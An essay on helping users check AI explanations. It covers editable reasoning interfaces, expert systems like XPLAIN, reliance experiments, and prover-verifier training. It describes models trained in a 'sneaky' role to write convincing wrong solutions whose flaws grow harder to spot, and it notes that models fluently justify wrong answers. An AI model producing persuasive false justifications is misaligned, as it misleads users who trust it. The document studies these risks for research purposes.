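Users can also intervene in a transcript before the model answers. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, an interface that displays DeepSeek-R1's transcript as a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part. Hippo also pauses and prompts the user for information when the transcript contains an assumption about them, such as their holiday budget. DeepSeek-R1 then writes its answer from the edited transcript.

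Editing has an advantage over asking "why" afterwards because it can change the answer. If a user deletes an assumption and the answer changes, they learn something about what the answer depended on. Hippo also highlights links between the answer and parts of the tree, but these are weaker evidence because a separate model, GPT-4o, draws them by comparing the meaning of the two texts. A link therefore doesn't show that one caused the other.

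Sixteen people used Hippo for one everyday dilemma and a plain, editable transcript for another. One dilemma was whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Participants then rated statements about each interface from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Plain transcript | Hippo | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
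| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Participants clearly felt more in control. But these results are all self-ratings, and the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study can't show that participants understood the model better or made better decisions. According to the abstract, Hippo lets users quickly identify "erroneous generations", but the study did not measure this.

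Seven people were more cautious with Hippo, seven were less cautious and two did not change. One of the less cautious people said that, after working on the reasoning, they trusted the response to match their feedback. People may trust an answer because they helped to shape it, even if it still contains the model's original mistake.

Participants rarely edited anything unless Hippo asked them a question. With the plain transcript, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said they knew they could edit but not where to start. But an early prototype that stopped to ask questions at every part of the tree demanded too much attention, and one participant in the study thought a model that needed so much confirmation was "not that good".

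Schröppel tested a narrower kind of editing on school maths problems, where people's answers could be right or wrong. Each of the 80 participants checked four solutions, two of which were wrong. When participants found a faulty step, they marked it and described the error. The model then kept the earlier steps and regenerated the rest.

Only 37 of the 80 participants correctly recognised that at least one answer was wrong, so most never got as far as a useful correction. Among the 37, feedback produced a correct solution 36% of the time with the self-contained steps Schröppel designed and 60% with ordinary working. These figures come from only 13 and 24 people, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups could correct single steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether correcting a step works better than asking the whole question again.

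A correction tool is little use to someone who hasn't noticed a mistake. Some newer interfaces try to make mistakes easier to notice. *Vis-CoT* (2025) draws the reasoning as a graph in which users can flag, remove or add steps. It can also mark steps where the model was less certain. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) shows how an error in one step spreads to later ones. The interactive formats that Zhou and colleagues tested helped students find faulty steps, so a good display may need to come before the editing tools.

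### Asking for the user's view first

A system can also begin by finding out what the user thinks. PEA did a version of this by suggesting improvements to programs that users had written. Researchers call a program that comments on a user's own work or plan a critiquing system. GUIDON responded to a student's hypothesis and the reason for it. Starting with the user's view lets the program focus on where they disagree, and it requires the user to form an opinion before reading the advice.

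But the critic has to judge the user's reason correctly. GUIDON rejected a student's reasonable point about a patient's age because of how far MYCIN's search had progressed.

Asking users for their opinion puts a hint in the conversation, and language models often follow hints. A safer design would save the user's answer, have the model solve the problem without seeing it, and only then ask the model to compare the two answers.

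Cognitive forcing, a related approach, makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report in *To Trust or to Think* that such measures can reduce overreliance. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tried leaving out part of the explanation in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

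Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, perhaps because people had to work out the missing part themselves. But everyone received a suggestion, so the experiments don't test the effect of asking for the user's answer first. Overreliance can also fall because people reject more suggestions of every kind, as Ben did in the earlier example, so the reduction alone doesn't show better judgement.

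An assistant could also phrase part of its explanation as a question. Sarkar cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which such questions helped people judge whether an argument was logical. In the earlier example of the car with a grinding noise, the assistant might ask, "Does it happen in every gear or only in third?" The user can check that on the road, and the answer helps show whether the gearbox is to blame.

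### How to test a follow-up feature

A fluent reply looks much the same whether it is true or false, so testers need questions whose answers they already know. They should start with a set of problems that resemble the users' own, including some that the assistant gets wrong, and then run these tests:

1. **Ask about the subject.** Question a term or a step in each answer, and have someone who knows the subject mark the replies.
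2. **Say "I don't understand".** Check that the assistant tries a different approach, such as an example after a definition, without changing the facts. Then ask a few users a question that they can answer only if they have understood.
3. **Ask about recorded actions.** Give the assistant tasks that involve searches, files or a calculator, and save the software's log. Ask what it opened and what it calculated, and include some things that it did not do.
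4. **Ask about a planted influence.** Add a user's opinion to some questions and run each question several times with and without it. Separate the cases in which the opinion clearly changes the answer from those in which it doesn't, then ask in both whether the opinion had any effect.
5. **Challenge right and wrong answers.** Reply "I think that's wrong" to both. Count how many wrong answers the assistant corrects and how many right ones it abandons.
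6. **Test it on users.** Give two groups the same answers, but let only one group ask follow-up questions. Compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

The fourth test needs both cases where the opinion changed the answer and cases where it didn't, because the first set alone can make an assistant look more honest than it is. Suppose an assistant admits an influence in 36 of 40 cases (90%) where the opinion changed the answer, but also in 30 of 40 cases where it made no difference. Only 36 of its 66 admissions, or 55%, are true. Someone who ignored the replies and assumed an influence in all 80 cases would be right 50% of the time.

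If an assistant does well on the first two tests but badly on the third and fourth, the developer can keep the feature for questions about the subject. For questions about what the assistant did, the software should display the log. If there is no log, the assistant should say that it can't tell.

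## Give reasons that the user can check

Letting users ask "why?" helps little if the system has no good reason to give. MYCIN's rules contained few reasons, so better dialogue alone would not have supplied them. Swartout addressed this by writing the reasons down first and having a computer build the program from them.

A language model can give a reason for almost any answer, but the reason may be false or may have played no part in producing the answer. Users therefore have to check it, and experiments suggest that they are much more likely to do so when checking is easy.

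### How XPLAIN kept its reasons

Programmers could have recorded the reasons for each step of the original digitalis program by storing a written explanation beside it. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, objects that a programmer could later change the code and forget to update the text, and that someone would have to anticipate every question. XPLAIN instead used an automatic programmer, called the writer, to produce its digitalis program from two stores of medical knowledge.

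One store, the domain model, lists what causes what. A simplified part of it looks like this:

```
low potassium   → increased automaticity
high calcium    → increased automaticity
more digitalis  → increased automaticity
increased automaticity → ventricular fibrillation
```

Automaticity is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. It can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening heart rhythm.

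The other store contains domain principles, which are general methods. The principle for anticipating drug toxicity has a goal, a rationale and a method. The rationale is a pattern to look for in the domain model: a finding that causes a dangerous change, where more of the drug causes the same change. The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and to maintain it otherwise. Nothing in the principle mentions digitalis or potassium. The writer gets from there to a specific step as follows:

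1. It starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks this into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds the principle that serves this goal.
3. It compares the principle's rationale with the domain model and finds two matches, low potassium and high calcium.
4. It fills in the method for each match. One result is an instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis if potassium is low.
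5. It places the new instructions under the goal they serve and breaks them down in turn, until it reaches simple built-in operations.

The writer keeps the resulting tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure. When the finished program asks for a patient's potassium level, the physician can type "why?", and XPLAIN builds its reply from the tree. It first gives the goal, which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity. Then it translates the rationale into English with the medical facts filled in: low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis also increases automaticity. Finally it gives the method, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low.

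If the physician also asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium. It can do this because it keeps track of which causes it has already explained. It also leaves out the record-keeping steps that cluttered the old program's explanations, because the principles label those steps as record-keeping.

XPLAIN could also describe the general principle and list the findings that principle applied to. This gave the physician something close to the strategy Clancey had found missing from MYCIN.

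### What this guaranteed

The writer created the potassium step because the domain model linked potassium to automaticity, and XPLAIN justified the step with the same link. Without that link, the writer would not have produced the step this way.

The justification could still be false. If a specialist had put a false cause into the domain model, XPLAIN would have used it both to build a bad step and to justify that step. But a physician who spotted the false cause would have found a fault in the program as well as in its explanation.

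Writing down causes can also expose doubtful steps. The old program classed advanced age and thyroid problems as causes of sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout later thought this was a mistake, because both tend to reduce kidney function and so slow the removal of the drug. The instruction to reduce the dose is the same in either case, but a causal model has to represent the difference.

The approach took a lot of work because someone had to supply the medical facts and principles, including details that a programmer might settle without comment. For example, the two steps for potassium and calcium do not determine what the program should do for a patient with both problems. It should reduce the digitalis dose for each problem, and the writer had to treat this as a further problem to solve.

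### What Explainable Expert Systems added

The Explainable Expert Systems project extended this method beyond medicine. Its main prototype was PEA, the program that advised users to replace SETQ with SETF in their LISP code. Paris explains that a conventional expert system would have contained a rule to make this replacement. PEA instead derived the replacement from more general knowledge. One of its plans was to improve a given characteristic of a program by applying changes that improve that characteristic. The domain model listed maintainability as a characteristic, and defined replacing a construct with one that has a more general use as a change that improves it. SETF has a more general use than SETQ, so the replacement qualifies, and PEA could give this as its reason.

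XPLAIN's writer matched principles to facts. The newer system could also restate a goal when no plan matched it. For instance, it could split a goal into parts that together covered it, or turn a goal about a set of symptoms into a separate goal for each symptom. It recorded these changes so it could explain them too.

The project also gave the system definitions of its terms. In *Explanations in knowledge systems*, Swartout, Paris and Moore list terminology, along with justifications and strategies, as knowledge that good explanations require. Definitions could have helped the user in Swartout's 1979 trials who did not know what the digitalis program meant by "stable" kidney function.

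Paris accepts that some programmers may not think SETF makes a program easier to maintain, and says this is why they need to see the rationale. The rationale is useful even to a programmer who rejects it. Someone who reads that PEA recommends SETF for its generality can decide that generality is not worth having in their program and ignore the advice.

### Did justifications help users?

Clancey and Swartout left open whether justifications helped users. Ye and Johnson tested this in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995). They asked 20 practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered trace, justification and strategy explanations. They then measured how far the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions.

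Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that users want to know why a step is right. But the sample was only 20 people, and because the system was simulated, the experiment did not test XPLAIN's method of producing justifications.

A justification that changes what users believe also doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Ye and Johnson expect their result to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, a persuasive justification for bad advice could do the most damage, because users can't easily discover the mistake.

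A larger experiment with language models, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), found this kind of harm. Each of 308 American adults got eight difficult factual questions, with answers from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words. The researchers define an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, whether or not that account describes how the model reached the answer, so the experiment tested justifications.

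When answers came without sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Explanations also reduced the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65.3% to 27.6%. A justification that looks good can therefore discourage people from asking the questions that might have exposed its flaws.

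### What carries over to language models

A language model can easily give the causal steps missing from MYCIN's tetracycline rule. For well-known subjects, language models have largely closed the gap Clancey found in the content of explanations.

XPLAIN's guarantee has not carried over to language models. To make their materials, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote fluent explanations for both, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Because the model could justify either answer, a justification was no evidence that its answer was right.

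Readers may not realise that a model's explanation can differ from how it reached its answer. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine took its explanations as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers, some because it cited sources and others because it set out steps. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

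A justification can still be useful without the guarantee, since a good reason is good even if it did not influence the model. But a physician who found a false cause in XPLAIN's domain model could correct it and have the writer rebuild the program. Correcting a false sentence in a language model's justification doesn't correct the model, and the sentence may have had no effect on the answer. Users can't rely on where the reason came from, so they have to be able to check the reason itself.

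### When people bother to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking is too much trouble. They tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path to the exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

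| Comparison | People | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or no explanation | 340 | Lower with the path in hard mazes (50 × 50 squares), no clear difference in easy (10 × 10) or medium (25 × 25) ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340, half of them from the first comparison | Lower with the highlighted path in medium and hard mazes |
| Path that turns blue after crossing a wall | 15, compared with earlier groups | Fell to 0% in hard mazes |
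| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent for each correct maze | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

The first result fits the argument. People can solve an easy maze about as quickly as they can check a highlighted path through it, so the path saves no work. In a hard maze, following the highlighted path is much quicker than searching for the exit.

The written directions are especially relevant to language models. They listed every move ("left, up, right...") and so contained the same information as the highlighted path. But people who received them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who received no explanation, because the information took too much effort to use.

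A fifth study, with 76 people, tried to measure how much money the saving was worth to them. Participants chose between full pay for a maze with only a suggestion and less pay for a maze that also came with an explanation. They gave up more pay for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues state their argument in words, but a small calculation makes it more precise. Suppose the AI is right with probability *q*, and a right answer is worth *B* more than a wrong one. Solving the problem costs the reader *S* and checking the explanation costs *C*, in the same units. If a check always exposes a wrong answer, and the reader then solves the problem correctly, the three choices are worth

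$$\text{accept}=qB,\qquad \text{check}=B-C-(1-q)S,\qquad \text{solve}=B-S.$$

Checking is therefore the best choice when

$$C<qS\qquad\text{and}\qquad C<(1-q)(B-S).$$

The left-hand condition is roughly that checking must take less effort than solving. The right-hand condition adds that the AI must be wrong often enough, and the answer must matter enough, to justify checking. This is consistent with the effect of the bonus. If the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the most extra effort a reader should put into checking, rather than simply accepting the answer, falls by three quarters.

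The calculation assumes that a check always works. This was possible in the maze experiments because people need no specialist knowledge to see that a path through a wall is wrong. A language model's justification for a wrong answer may contain no such visible fault.

An everyday assistant can make checking easier in at least three ways:

| What comes with the answer | What the user does | What can still go wrong |
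|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Opens a source and compares it with the answer | The source may be unreliable or beside the point, and the user may not open it |
| A test or formal proof | Runs the test, or has a program check the proof | It may cover too few cases or the wrong question |
| Text trained to be easy to check | Reads the argument and looks for a mistake | A wrong argument may still be convincing |

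### Cited sources

Kim and colleagues also tested links to sources. For each question, they randomly chose three of the links that the search engine Perplexity returned. All the sources were real and relevant, and most appeared accurate.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
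| Judged correctly overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Sources alone led people to accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Explanations did not have this effect. The overall scores are close to or below 50% because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test. When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

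The benefit was modest, probably because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people clicked, they judged 37.0% of wrong answers correctly, compared with 24.2% when they had links but did not use them. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from clickers being more careful in general.

We would expect people to click rarely if they weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. People who clicked spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who didn't. Everyone received the same payment however many questions they got right, so the extra minute earned them no more money. People clicked on sources more often in the think-aloud study, 63.8% of the time compared with 25.8%.

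Sources can also reassure people who do not read them. Adding links to wrong answers that had no explanation raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Real products may cite worse sources than this experiment did. Even a relevant passage can mislead, as the dermatology experiment showed.

People did not always catch errors that were easier to check, either. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Across the three explanations that contradicted themselves, people accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations. An assistant could help by quoting the deciding sentence beside its answer and highlighting figures that conflict, so that the user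 has less to search for.

### Tests and proofs

Users can verify some answers without knowing how the model found them. If an assistant says that 8,633 is 89 × 97, the user can confirm it with one multiplication, whereas finding the factors by trying each prime number in turn takes up to 24 divisions.

A formal proof extends this to arguments too long to check by hand. The model writes the proof in a language that a proof checker can read, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The user doesn't have to read the proof, but still has to check that the statement it proves is the one they care about. Suppose a developer wants proof that a booking system never gives two groups the same room at once. If the formal statement covers only bookings that start at the same time, the proof can be correct and the system could still book a second group into a room halfway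 through the first group's meeting.

Ordinary tests are weaker because they cover only the cases someone has tried. A spreadsheet formula that gives the right total for ten customers may fail for one who has received a refund. The user can reduce this risk by testing cases whose answers they already know, including unusual ones.

None of these experiments gave people answers with formal proofs, so the argument for tests and proofs rests mainly on arithmetic and logic. The closest evidence is the maze path that turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody in the small group that saw this display followed the AI's wrong suggestions, apparently because the display checked the path for them.

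### Text trained to be easy to check

Many answers have no decisive test, so the user has only an argument to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write arguments in which people could find any mistakes. The OpenAI team used models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems.

They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

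The researchers then set up a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers rewarded a larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. They repeatedly retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles so that it learned to reject the sneaky ones.

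Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. This is good evidence that text written for a weaker model can also become easier for people to judge. But the model solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

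The training that produces clear arguments also carries a risk, because it produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong ones. The flaws in this model's sneaky solutions became subtler, and people became worse at spotting them, although that result comes from a pilot study with design faults.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by separating the model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct. Kim and Lee (2026) took a similar approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, training one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 56.9% with the translator and 57.0% without it.

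In the same tests, a single model trained with a method similar to Kirchner's scored only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They used small, old models and did not test the translations on people. The translator keeps the solver's wrong answers, so its value depends on whether readers can spot the errors in them.

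Such a translation is an after-the-fact explanation, so it may help users check the answer, but it does not replace the raw transcript as evidence of how the solver worked.

Better models will not necessarily write clearer arguments without such training. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tested how well two small models could finish a problem when given part of a stronger model's transcript. Across 12 reasoning models, those with higher accuracy tended to write less useful transcripts, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness. But Kimi-K2, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a model can evidently be both accurate and useful to a weaker one. The abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is therefore too strong.

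### Two questions from an accountant

The same person may find one explanation worth checking and another not. In an invented example, an accountant receives a payment of £1,284.50 with no reference and wants to know which of 60 unpaid invoices it covers. The assistant names three, for £412.30, £389.75 and £482.45.

There are 34,220 ways to choose three invoices from 60, so searching by hand could easily take an hour. Looking up the three amounts and adding them takes about a minute. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time and a wrong match would take three hours to sort out. In the earlier notation, with times in minutes, *q* is 0.9, *S* is 60 and *B* is 180. A check is worth making if it takes less than 54 minutes (0.9 × 60) and less than 12 minutes (0.1 × 120), and this one takes about a minute.

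Even this check has limits. Another set of invoices might add up to the same total, so the accountant may want to confirm the match with the customer. And if the assistant had reported that no combination fits, the accountant would have had nothing to add up and could have checked the answer only by running a search.

Later, the accountant asks whether £40,000 is enough to set aside for customers who may never pay. The assistant says yes and gives three reasons: most of the late payers have paid in the end, the largest debtor has new orders, and the industry is recovering. These reasons are sensible and would probably make the advice more acceptable, as justifications did for Ye and Johnson's auditors.

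To check them, the accountant has to go through the payment records, find out whether the orders are real and decide how much the state of the industry matters. This is most of the work of making the estimate, so it also takes about an hour. The explanation fails both conditions, and a busy accountant may well accept the figure unchecked.

Suppose instead that the accountant would lose 20 hours to a wrong estimate. Checking would then be better than accepting, because it takes less than 0.1 × (1,200 − 60) = 114 minutes. But checking is better than solving the problem only if it takes less than 54 minutes, and it would still take longer than that. The accountant would therefore do better to make an independent estimate and compare it with the assistant's.

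The assistant could reduce the work by linking each claim about late payers to the relevant lines in the ledger. The accountant could then check those claims in a few minutes, but would still have to judge whether they justify £40,000.
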